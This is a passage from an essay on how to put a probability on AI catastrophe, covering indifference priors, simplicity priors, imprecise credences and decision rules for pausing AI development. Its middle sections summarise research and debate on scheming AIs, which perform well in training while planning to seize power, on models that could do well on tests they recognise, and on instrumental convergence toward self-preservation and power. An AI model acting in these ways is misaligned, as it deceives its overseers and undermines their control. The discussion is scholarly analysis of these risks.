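| No powerful AI; safe powerful AI; catastrophe | 1/3 |
| No powerful AI; safe powerful AI; extinction; mass death short of extinction; permanent loss of control without mass death | 3/5 |

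The problem remains even when we have some evidence. If good forecasts fixed the probability of no powerful AI at 40%, maximum entropy would give catastrophe a probability of 30% with the second list and 45% with the third.

Another approach, as in Laplace's rule, is to spread credence over the possible values of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance is between one in a million and one in ten. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is halfway along it, at about 5%. But someone could instead give equal credence to each order of magnitude, with a fifth between one in a million and one in 100,000, a fifth between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and so on. The average is then

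$$\frac{0.1-0.000001}{\ln(0.1/0.000001)}\approx 0.0087$$

or about 0.9%. The first method puts 90% of the credence on chances above 1%, while the second puts only 20% there. Both look like ways of having no opinion. The second also depends on the lower limit, which is hard to know. Moving it from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the average to 0.5%, but leaves the first method's answer at 5%.

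Objective Bayesians disagree about whether to spread credence over outcomes or over chances. Masterton, in *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian* (2015), recommends chances. The difference matters for the seven safe inventions discussed earlier. If every sequence of safe and fatal inventions is equally likely, the eighth invention has a 1/2 chance of being fatal however many safe ones came before it, so people never learn from experience. If every possible chance of a fatal invention is equally likely, the probability that the eighth is fatal is Laplace's 1/9. Masterton's choice is clearly better here, but it leaves open whether to spread credence over chances or over their orders of magnitude.

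### Bertrand's paradox and the search for a natural division

In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle, meaning a straight line between two points on its edge, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. He found three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord and choose the other at random along the edge. Put a corner of the triangle at the fixed end, and its corners divide the edge into three equal arcs. The chord is long enough only if its other end falls in the arc opposite, so the probability is 1/3.
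- Choose the chord's distance from the centre at random. The chord is long enough if it passes within half a radius of the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area. The midpoint must lie in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method of drawing a random chord treats some set of possibilities as equally likely. The paradox is that the phrase "random chord" doesn't specify which set to use, and neither does the statement "we know nothing about AI".

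Jaynes replied in 1973 that the question contains more information than it seems to. It doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't change if the circle is slightly smaller or further to one side. Only the second method passes that test. Jaynes also threw straws at a circle on the floor, and the results matched that method's answer.

This is a good solution for straws, but it relies on a physical symmetry. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) warns that spreading credence evenly without knowing the relevant symmetries "can be a dangerous business". Moving the circle plainly shouldn't change the answer, but nobody has found a comparable change to the AI problem. Maximum entropy doesn't avoid the difficulty. For a continuous quantity, such as an unknown chance, its formula needs a scale that defines "evenly spread". *Maximum Probability Theorem* (2019) repeats Kass and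 Wasserman's point that this is circular, because choosing the scale is much like choosing the prior.

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends the principle of indifference without relying on symmetries. He argues that some variables are more fundamental because they explain others, and that indifference should apply only to the most fundamental ones. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. A cube has a 1/2 chance of having sides under 1 cm if all lengths are equally likely, but a 1/8 chance if all volumes are, because a 1 cm cube has an eighth of the volume of a 2 cm cube. If the factory sets its machines by length, length explains volume, so Huemer would choose 1/2.

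This rules out the first row of the table above. A catastrophe would depend on other things, such as whether developers can detect dangerous aims in an AI, so nobody should apply indifference to it directly. But we still have to choose which causes to use. Carlsmith's six premises and the four survival stories are both plausible lists, and they gave different probabilities of catastrophe earlier when every item got 50%. Choosing between them requires knowing how a catastrophe would come about, which is what people disagree about.

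John Norton has a deeper objection, which Benétreau-Dupin (2014) discusses in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*. Norton argues that indifference turns ignorance into improbability. Suppose someone has no idea how many words there are in *The Tempest*, except that 20,000 different totals seem equally plausible. Indifference gives each total a probability of 1 in 20,000, which they might also give to something they had good reason to disbelieve, such as Shakespeare having written a film script in 1956. The more alternatives there are, the lower the probability of each, and a well-known argument for expecting dangerous AI relies on a very long list of alternatives.

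### Counting the goals an AI might have

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general pattern of a *counting argument*. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. The most careful version for AI comes from Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*. A *schemer*, in his terms, is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He argues as follows:

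1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it must want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, or as many staples, could collect gold coins for now so that developers leave it alone. This assumes that scheming would actually work.
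3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The step from 3 to 4 relies on indifference, and Carlsmith himself doubts it. Suppose Bob is eating out in a town with 100 Chinese restaurants and 10 Mexican ones. Indifference between restaurants gives a 91% chance that he is at a Chinese one, but indifference between cuisines gives 50%. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Training might similarly favour one whole class of AI over another.

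A large imbalance can also be easier to overcome than it sounds. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, which is more than a million trillion trillion to one. If each small adjustment in training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 adjustments are enough to cancel the imbalance. Training a very large model may take over a million adjustments.

Carlsmith therefore relies on what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up as a schemer, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is unprincipled. He put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming developers use standard methods to train an AI that has coherent goals, understands its situation and is somewhat better than humans. This isn't an estimate of catastrophe, since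 a schemer might never get an opportunity to take power, or might try and fail.

### The same argument about addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parody of the counting argument. Training adjusts a neural network until it gives the right answers to a set of examples. A network that has learned the general pattern must give specific answers to new examples, but one that has only memorised the old examples can give any answers to new ones. There are far more ways to memorise than to learn the pattern, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that memorise.

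They discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, and the network saw only 992 of the questions. The number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. If all of these were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a given new question right. In fact, networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

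Neural networks can represent functions that fit their training examples but fail on new ones, yet ordinary training avoids these functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored under 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though the bad networks were close by in parameter space. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting functions can't help us predict what training will produce, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

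In the online discussion, Evan Hubinger and others replied that the parody counts the wrong things. Many more settings of a network's internal numbers produce simple functions than complicated ones. Counting settings instead of functions leads to the correct prediction that networks will learn to add. This reply defends counting as a method, but it makes the conclusion about schemers much harder to reach. Someone would have to show that more settings produce schemers than produce AIs with the intended goal, and nobody has done that count.

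The analogy between memorising and scheming is also imperfect. A network that has memorised its examples does badly on new ones, so developers notice, and over decades they have chosen methods that avoid the problem. A schemer would do well on any test it recognised as one, so developers might not find out that their methods had failed. The success of ordinary training is therefore weaker evidence that training avoids scheming than that it avoids memorising.

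Huemer's rule doesn't settle the matter either, because we can't apply it until we know whether an AI's goals or its behaviours are more fundamental, which is a factual question about how AI systems work. If an AI has a distinct internal goal that explains its behaviour, the rule might let us be indifferent between goals but not between behaviours. The argument about scheming would then survive and the parody would fail. Belrose and Pope think a goal is only a convenient summary of learned behaviour, in which case the behaviour is more fundamental.

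Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals, taken alone, is very weak evidence about which one training will produce. But that doesn't justify putting the probability of scheming at 0.1%. If an argument for a high probability fails, people should return to what they would have believed without it, which needn't be close to zero. Belrose and Pope do give other reasons to doubt scheming, such as evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply once it can escape. Whether a figure as low as 0.1% is justified depends on how strong those reasons are.

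### What randomly chosen desires would favour

Bostrom has argued that even an AI with random desires would probably seek survival, resources and better technology, because these help with almost any goal. This is the *instrumental convergence* thesis. If it is true, we could conclude that catastrophe is likely without knowing what the AI wants. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis mathematically in *Instrumental Divergence*.

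Gallow assigns each possible outcome a random number for how much the AI wants it. The numbers are independent and have the same expected value, and high numbers are as likely as low ones. The AI then chooses the act with the highest expected value by those numbers. If it has only two acts to choose from, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are.

With three or more acts, some become more likely to be chosen than others. If the values of outcomes follow a bell curve, the AI tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with one certain outcome has the full spread of the curve, while the value of an act with four equally likely outcomes is an average of four numbers, which has half the spread. The certain act is more often the best one available, and more often the worst. The effect can be small, as in one of Gallow's illustrations, where the AI chooses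 three such acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow found two other tendencies:

- *Keeping options open.* Suppose the AI can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the ten, so it has a 90% chance of waiting.
- *Keeping its desires.* Suppose that the AI can choose between two outcomes if it keeps its present desires, but will certainly get a third if it changes them. If all three values come from the same distribution, the best of the first two beats the third two times out of three.

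Neither tendency amounts to seeking survival or power. Gallow imagines an AI that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which leads to another choice if it survives. An AI with random desires is more likely to choose roulette, because more choices can follow it. He also points out that an AI can be more likely to wipe out humanity than to take up dancing and still be unlikely to do either. He concludes that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

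Gallow's assumptions are also questionable, because real desires have patterns. Someone who wants a world with a million paperclips probably also wants one with a million and one, so the strengths of those two desires shouldn't be independent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the independence assumption and gets a result more favourable to Bostrom. If one position lets an AI do everything that another does and more, an AI with random desires is more likely to choose it.

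But most pairs of positions don't compare so neatly. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the AI can rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, giving it a 3/12 chance against 1/12 for each of the others. An AI that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, where its chance of avoiding that outcome is 1 rather than 0.92. An AI that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 0.25 rather than 0.11. So if we don't know what the AI wants, we can't tell which position it will choose.

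Tarsney thinks the prediction is more reliable for an AI with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. This is a reason for concern, but it assumes the AI is already in a very strong position. He also stresses that he hasn't argued that actual AI systems will have anything like random goals.

### Trained models are not a random draw

When Bostrom set out the thesis in 2012, nobody could observe how a general-purpose AI acquired its goals. Researchers have since seen much of what training does, and the results don't look like random draws from a list of goals.

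In one experiment, developers trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when they moved it. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. An enormous number of strange goals would have fitted those games equally well, but the agent learned the intended one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes another agent, trained to open chests with keys, that came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and neglected the chests. Its goal was wrong but obviously connected to its training.

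Thorstad also argues that language models understand human morality well enough to avoid grossly misreading instructions. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model knew the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, because a scheming model would say the same thing.

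These findings undermine the premise of ignorance. An objective Bayesian has to match what is known before spreading credence evenly, and people now know that trained systems tend to acquire goals related to what developers rewarded. An AI that wants only paperclips for no reason should therefore get much less credence. This doesn't make the probability of catastrophe negligible, because a goal can be related to the intended one and still be dangerous. Thorstad notes that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The risk depends on how often near misses are disastrous rather than harmless, and we can't learn that by counting goals.

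Researchers can instead measure behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests versions of the model OLMo-3 from different points in its training on six kinds of task in which pursuits like self-preservation could be useful. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the "instrumental rate" is the share of answers that score above 0.5. This rate applies only to the models and tasks tested, but it is the sort of known frequency that objective Bayesians want credences to match.

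### Simplicity and the choice of language

A simplicity prior seems to avoid the problem of dividing up possibilities, because it doesn't treat them equally. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact version. Treat each hypothesis as a computer program that produces the data we observe and predicts what comes next. If a program is ℓ bits (ones and zeros) long, give it a weight of 2^−ℓ. The prior probability of some data *x* is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with *x*:

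$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the computer, or programming language, that runs the programs. A 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. A program's weight, 2^−ℓ, is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each of its bits. Solomonoff's prior therefore also applies the principle of indifference, but to strings of code instead of hypotheses.

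The prior is attractive because it covers every hypothesis that a computer could express and gives more weight to simple patterns, much as scientists do. Computers can at best approximate it, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish running. A bigger problem for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for sorting a list needs one short instruction where another needs a page.

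The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. Let *K*_A(*x*) be the length of the shortest program for *x* in language A, and *K*_B(*x*) the length in language B. Someone can write a translator in A that runs any program written in B. A program in A then never needs to be longer than the translator plus the program in B, and the same holds the other way round. So

$$|K_A(x)-K_B(x)|\le c$$

where *c* is the length of the longer translator and doesn't depend on *x*. For data millions of bits long, a translator of a few thousand bits makes little difference. For a choice between two theories about the future of AI, it can decide the answer. If *c* is 1,000 bits, the theorem allows two languages to give the same theory weights that differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

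*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applies this to the surgery and asteroid stories. One language might have short expressions for Yudkowsky's ideas about misaligned AI, and another for Bostrom's ideas about medical risk. Suppose one group of theories implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and another implies 2%. If the first group is 10 bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight, and the weighted average is 89.9%. If a different language makes the second group 10 bits shorter, the average is 2.1%. Averaging over all the theories doesn't help, because the language determines the weights, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that one language was the right one. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has written either group of theories as a program.

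Carlsmith notes that people often dismiss the constant as unimportant without checking, or assume that simplicity is an objective property that every language roughly measures. He is unsure about that, and prefers a definition suited to the question of which goals training produces, based on how many of a network's *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts) a goal would use up. Simpler goals leave more parameters for other work. This might favour schemers, because the many goals that could lead to scheming may include simpler ones.

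His rough calculation suggests that the saving is tiny. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts like honesty, each concept takes up a millionth of its parameters. A schemer also has to work out that it should play along with training. If that takes 10 of the 10,000 steps available for each answer, it uses 0.1% of the model's computing, a thousand times the share of parameters it saves. Parameters and steps aren't interchangeable, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it shows that simplicity needn't favour scheming, and that the argument from simplicity is better when it is about a specific machine.

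### What the rules exclude

Although the rules don't produce a unique prior on AI catastrophe, they do forbid some.

Objective Bayesian priors rule out certainty. Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, so no possible future starts at zero. Williamson's version also rules out near-certainty unless the evidence or the structure of the problem forces it, according to the University of Kent's *Objective Bayesianism*. Someone who starts with a 1/2 probability of catastrophe and ends up at 99.99% needs evidence with a combined Bayes factor of 9,999, which a count of possible goals doesn't provide. Someone who starts at 1/3 and ends up at one in a million needs reassuring evidence with a factor of about 1/500,000, and never having seen an AI catastrophe falls far short of that.

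Objective Bayesian principles also rule out using 50% as the default answer to every unfamiliar question. Extinction, mass death short of extinction, and loss of control without mass death can't each have a probability of 1/2, because they exclude one another and the total would be 150%. The principles also rule out treating AI systems' goals as if they were chosen at random when we know how those systems are turning out.

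None of this establishes whether the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 20%. Suppose the evidence showed only that it was somewhere in that range. Maximizing entropy would still give a single number, 20%, because that is the value in the range closest to 50%. Someone might reasonably object that this evidence gives them no more reason to believe 20% than 5%.

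## Imprecise credences: a range in place of a number

Someone who has no more reason to put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% than at 5% could refuse to choose between them. They might say that their credence is the whole range from 1% to 20%, and that no single number in it is what they really think. Philosophers call this an *imprecise credence*. Its defenders believe it describes limited evidence more honestly than any one number could.

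### What the range represents

A person's imprecise credence comes from a *credal set*, a set of probability functions that each give a precise probability to every claim the person has a view about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The person has a definite view where all the members agree and suspends judgement where they differ. Each member updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule.

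The bag in the last section holds 100 balls, with 40 red and the rest blue or green in unknown proportions. An objective Bayesian gives blue a probability of 30%. A credal set could instead contain every probability function that gives red 40%, so that blue and green each range from 0% to 60%. These ranges omit the fact that the probabilities of blue and green must add up to 60% in each function, so a full description of the person's beliefs needs the whole set.

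A credal set differs from a *confidence interval*, which is a range that estimates an unknown quantity, such as the share of voters who support a party. The method for calculating a 95% confidence interval gives a range that contains the true value in 95% of samples. A person whose credal set runs from 1% to 20% needn't think there is a true probability of AI catastrophe inside that range. If they thought the true probability was either 1% or 9%, with equal likelihood, they would have a precise credence of 5%.

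An imprecise credence also differs from being unsure of one's own opinion. Someone who is unsure in this way might have a credence of 7% but only be able to report "5% to 10%". Isaac Levi, an early advocate of credal sets, described a different case, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, in which a person refuses to give a number because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't warrant one. Even perfect insight into their own mind wouldn't give that person a number.

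Third, an imprecise credence could be confused with a precise one that would shift easily. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased, has never been tossed. A person could give heads 50% for both. But if each coin then lands heads once, the first credence hardly moves, while the second rises to 67% by Laplace's rule. The first credence is more *resilient*. A single probability function can therefore reflect how little evidence there is by how much it would change in response to more.

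Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends stating a precise number and then how far it might move. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and add that another five hours of work would probably change the figure by 6 points. Saying "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely" loses information. In the studies Lewis cites, sorting forecasts into seven bins made even mediocre forecasters significantly less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly reduced accuracy only for superforecasters, though Lewis suspects the others also lost a little accuracy that the studies were too small to detect.

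This is good advice for anyone who has a best estimate, but defenders of credal sets think that in some cases people shouldn't have one.

### Why thin evidence might not support a number

The philosopher James Joyce holds that the proper response to ambiguous or incomplete evidence is to "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, develops a similar case based on arbitrariness. Applied to AI catastrophe, the argument goes roughly like this:

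1. A person should hold one credence rather than another only if their evidence, or a sound rule for interpreting it, favours that credence.
2. Nothing in our evidence about AI, and no sound rule, favours 3% over 4% or 4% over 3%.
3. So nobody has a good reason to hold exactly 3% or exactly 4%.
4. A credal set that includes both doesn't require anyone to choose.
5. So a person with this evidence should have a credal set instead of a single credence.

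An objective Bayesian would reject the second premise, but the rules in the last section gave several answers for AI and no way to choose among them. It is also hard to think of an observation about AI that would make 3% right and 4% wrong.

The first premise is easier to doubt. William James argued that people may believe what they like as long as it is consistent with their evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, points out that a defender of precise credences can be a permissivist. The evidence might allow both 3% and 4%, even though every rational person has to hold one or the other. A person could pick between them without a reason, as a shopper can with two identical tins of soup.

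The shopper has to take a tin to have soup, but the two sides disagree about whether a person has to have a precise credence, so the comparison doesn't help Elga's side much. It does suggest that the argument proves less than Joyce wants. If picking a number without a reason is harmless, then rationality permits a credal set without requiring one.

### How evidence moves a range

Suppose a person's credence in AI catastrophe runs from 0.1% to 20%, and they hear the sabotage news from the start of this discussion, which has a Bayes factor of 10. The bottom of the range rises to about 1%, as the sceptic's credence did, and the top goes from odds of 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%. The table shows how other evidence would change the same range.

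| Combined Bayes factor | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.001% | 0.25% |
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 2.4% |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 71% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.96% |

In every row, the odds at the upper end are about 250 times the odds at the lower end, just as the ratio between the sceptic's odds and the worrier's stayed the same. Evidence that multiplies every member's odds by the same factor can move the range, but it can't change that ratio. In percentage points, the range first grows from 20 to 87 and shrinks only when the evidence is strong enough to make even the lowest probability high.

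A range can narrow in odds if its members imply different Bayes factors, as they tend to over a long series of similar cases. Suppose a credal set for dangerous inventions contains every Beta(*a*, *b*) prior with *a* + *b* = 2. Before the first invention, the members' probabilities that it will be fatal run from just above 0% to just under 100%. After *n* safe inventions, a member's probability is *a*/(2 + *n*), so the top of the range falls to just under 2/(2 + *n*). That is 22% after seven safe inventions and 2.4% after 81, leaving aside the problem that nobody observes their own extinction. The range narrows because members with a higher probability of disaster gave each safe invention a lower probability, so their estimates fell further.

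A range can also be so wide that evidence doesn't move it at all, which is called *belief inertia*. Suppose a person's credence in AI catastrophe this century covers every number between 0 and 1, and some new evidence has a Bayes factor of 10 for every prior in that range. The range after updating is still 0 to 1, because every posterior between 0 and 1 can be reached from a prior with a tenth of its odds. Even a Bayes factor of a million would leave the range unchanged, since it would raise a prior of one in a billion to only 0.1%.

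The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result because he considered complete ignorance a trivial state from which one shouldn't expect to learn much. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes instead that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal to remove from the set any probability function that gave the evidence an extremely low probability before it arrived. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of credal sets doesn't suffer from inertia. The set of Beta priors avoided inertia because the condition *a* + *b* = 2 excluded priors strong enough to outweigh any realistic amount of evidence.

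It is awkward for defenders of credal sets to exclude any credence function that is compatible with the evidence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses the view that a set should include every such function. Some of these functions treat the past as no guide to the future. They are compatible with any evidence, and no evidence changes their predictions. Excluding them requires a standard beyond the evidence, such as the objective Bayesian rule against unsupported near-certainty. That standard seems reasonable, but adopting it means admitting that evidence alone doesn't determine the range.

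### Are two arbitrary numbers better than one?

If 3% is arbitrary, a range of 0.1% to 20% might seem even more so, since somebody had to choose both ends and could have chosen 0.2% and 25% instead.

DiGiovanni admits that the endpoints are partly arbitrary. He thinks our beliefs are vague, so any exact boundary will misrepresent them slightly, just as it would be silly to say that a heap must contain at least 1,000,026 grains of sand. A range can still be less arbitrary than a single number. It lets a person say that the evidence rules out 90% but not 5%, without claiming a preference for 3% over 4% that they don't have.

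This is a fair answer as long as nothing important depends on the exact endpoints. If a decision changes at 20%, two people whose ranges stop at 19% and 21% may act differently for no good reason, and a precise credence of 20% would have been no worse.

Carr (2019) argues that precise credences can serve the purpose of imprecise ones better if people also acknowledge their uncertainty about which credence their evidence supports. Someone torn equally between 2% and 10% would naturally average the two and hold a credence of 6%.

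DiGiovanni objects that we have no better way to choose the weights for averaging than we had to choose the original number. Equal weights don't help, for the same reason indifference failed before. Suppose someone calculates the risk by multiplying two probabilities, each anywhere from 10% to 90%. The risk is then between 1% and 81%, with a midpoint of 41%. If they instead multiply the midpoints of the two probabilities, they get 50% × 50%, or 25%. Intuitive weights might be better than equal ones, but intuition can be biased in unfamiliar territory, and people may be as unsure about the weights as they were about the risk.

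### A coin that seems to destroy knowledge

The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle in which a person with a credal set learns something apparently useless and ends up knowing less. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim *q* is true. *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle* (Lingamneni 2014) uses the example "Charibert I of France reigned before Chilperic I". A friend who knows the answer paints over both sides of a fair coin so you can't tell heads from tails. The friend then writes "*q*" on one side and "not *q*" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin is tossed and lands with "*q*" showing.

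The coin has now landed heads if *q* is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in *q*. Before the toss, you gave heads 50%, while your credence in *q* ranged from 0% to 100%. For a member of your credal set who gives *q* a probability of *x*, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{heads}\mid \text{“}q\text{” showing})=\frac{\tfrac12 x}{\tfrac12 x+\tfrac12(1-x)}=x$$

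Your credence in heads therefore spreads from exactly 50% to the whole range from 0% to 100%, which is called *dilation*. The same would have happened if "not *q*" had been showing, since each member would then have moved to 1 − *x*. So you knew before looking that you would lose your precise credence in heads. White concludes that your credence in *q* should have been 50% from the start.

Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that the puzzle puts Joyce's version of the view in conflict with the *reflection principle*, which requires your present credences to match the ones you expect to hold later. If you are certain that your credence in heads will soon be the range 0% to 100%, the principle seems to require you to have that range now.

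For most credences, seeing which side of the painted coin is showing gives you evidence about whether it landed heads. Much of the puzzle's force comes from the mistaken feeling that it doesn't. Suppose *q* is "AI will cause a catastrophe this century", your friend is an oracle, and you have a precise credence of 5% in *q*. If "*q*" is showing, you should be 95% sure that the coin landed tails. The toss is irrelevant only if your credence in *q* is exactly 50%, so if your credal set includes other credences, the toss ought to change your credence in heads.

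The conflict with reflection also looks weaker when we follow individual members. A member who gives *q* 90% will move to 90% for heads if "*q*" shows and to 10% if "not *q*" does. The two results are equally likely, so the member's average later credence is 50%, as the principle requires. The range is the same after either result, but the members at the top after one are at the bottom after the other.

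Lingamneni defends dilation with a long series of tosses, each using a different claim about French history. Someone who follows White will buy or sell a $1 bet on heads for 50 cents after seeing each result. An opponent who gets 70% of French history questions right can wait for those questions, choose a side each time and win 70% of the bets. A person whose credence has dilated refuses to bet and loses nothing. White's side can reply that this caution gives up profit, because the same person would refuse to buy the bet for 33 cents even though half of all tosses land heads. Lingamneni answers that the person should buy if the seller has to offer the bet after every toss, and be suspicious if the seller can choose when to offer it. This is sensible, but it comes from thinking about the seller, not from the credal set.

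Dilation is a problem because someone who expects their credences to dilate might have a reason not to look at the coin. With precise credences, by contrast, a standard theorem shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Bradley and Steele explore two remedies in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*: changing the rule for updating and excluding credal sets that dilate.

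### Deciding whether to pause AI

A person with a precise credence can choose the option with the best expected result. With a credal set, different members may favour different options, so the person needs another rule. These are three of the main ones:

- *Maximality*: reject an option only if some single alternative is better according to every member.
- *E-admissibility*, which Levi used as part of a longer rule: reject an option unless at least one member considers it the best available.
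- *Worst-case expected value*: find the lowest expected value that any member gives each option, and choose the option for which this is highest.

DiGiovanni's main example is a campaign to pause AI development. A pause could give safety researchers and political institutions time to prepare. It could also come too early, when AI models are still too different from the dangerous ones for research on them to help. Careful developers might obey it while reckless ones caught up. DiGiovanni imagines someone who thinks hard about this and still can't say whether a pause is more likely to lower the risk or raise it. If forced to guess, they would say "lower", but the guess would feel arbitrary. He represents their credence that a pause would lower the risk as a range from 45% to 65%.

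To see what the rules recommend, suppose all the members agree that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a pause, 8% if a pause helps and 12% if it backfires. Add a shorter pause that has half the effect in either direction and carries an extra risk of 0.05 points because it is harder to enforce. The expected risks are:

| Option | Risk, if a pause has a 45% chance of helping | Risk, if it has a 65% chance | Maximality | E-admissibility | Worst case |
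|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 10.2% | 9.4% | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| No pause | 10% | 10% | Allowed | Allowed | Chosen |
| Short pause | 10.15% | 9.75% | Allowed | Rejected | Rejected |

Maximality allows all three options, because no option beats another according to every member. E-admissibility excludes the short pause, because no member ranks it first. Members that assign a pause more than a 50% chance of helping rank the full pause first, and the others rank not pausing first. The worst-case rule selects not pausing, because either kind of pause might raise the risk above 10%.

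The option that the worst-case rule favours depends on where the members differ, even though the rule looks cautious. Suppose the members that give a pause a 65% chance of helping also assign a 20% risk without one, while those that give it a 45% chance assign a 5% risk. The size of the pause's effect stays the same. The worst case is now 20% without a pause and 19.4% with one. The rule uses only the member with the highest risk each time, so it recommends the full pause.

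Worst-case reasoning explains some common choices. In a problem by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No precise probabilities fit both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. The worst-case rule fits both, because the lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". It remains controversial whether these preferences are rational.

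Suspending judgement about the pause also differs from being exactly 50% sure that it would help. At exactly 50%, the slightest new evidence should be enough to reach a verdict. DiGiovanni imagines that an open letter calling for a pause grows from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If the added signatures have a Bayes factor of 1.05, the range moves from 45–65% to about 46–66%, and someone with that range still can't say whether a pause would help. They would need a Bayes factor of at least 1.22 to bring the lower end up to 50%.

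### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for acting on imprecise credences is acceptable. Suppose your credence in some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, is 10% to 80%. You care only about money, and you know that someone is about to offer you two bets, one straight after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
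| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Refusing both bets seems irrational, because accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. A person with a precise credence would always accept at least one, because bet A is favourable at any credence below 60% and bet B at any credence above 40%. But maximality and E-admissibility allow you to refuse each bet when it is offered, and the worst-case rule requires you to.

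A stricter rule, such as always betting according to the middle of your range, 45%, could prevent this. But then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. If the evidence can justify that exact price, it is hard to see why it couldn't justify a credence of exactly 45%.

Elga also objects to two rules that connect the decisions. Under the first, refusing bet A should narrow your credence to 60–80%, so that you accept bet B. But refusing a bet gives you no evidence about the weather. Under the second, you should plan to accept B if you refuse A, and then keep to the plan. But after you refuse A, B's payoffs are the same as they would have been if nobody had offered you A. If you care only about money, it is hard to explain why you could refuse B when it is offered alone but not after refusing A.

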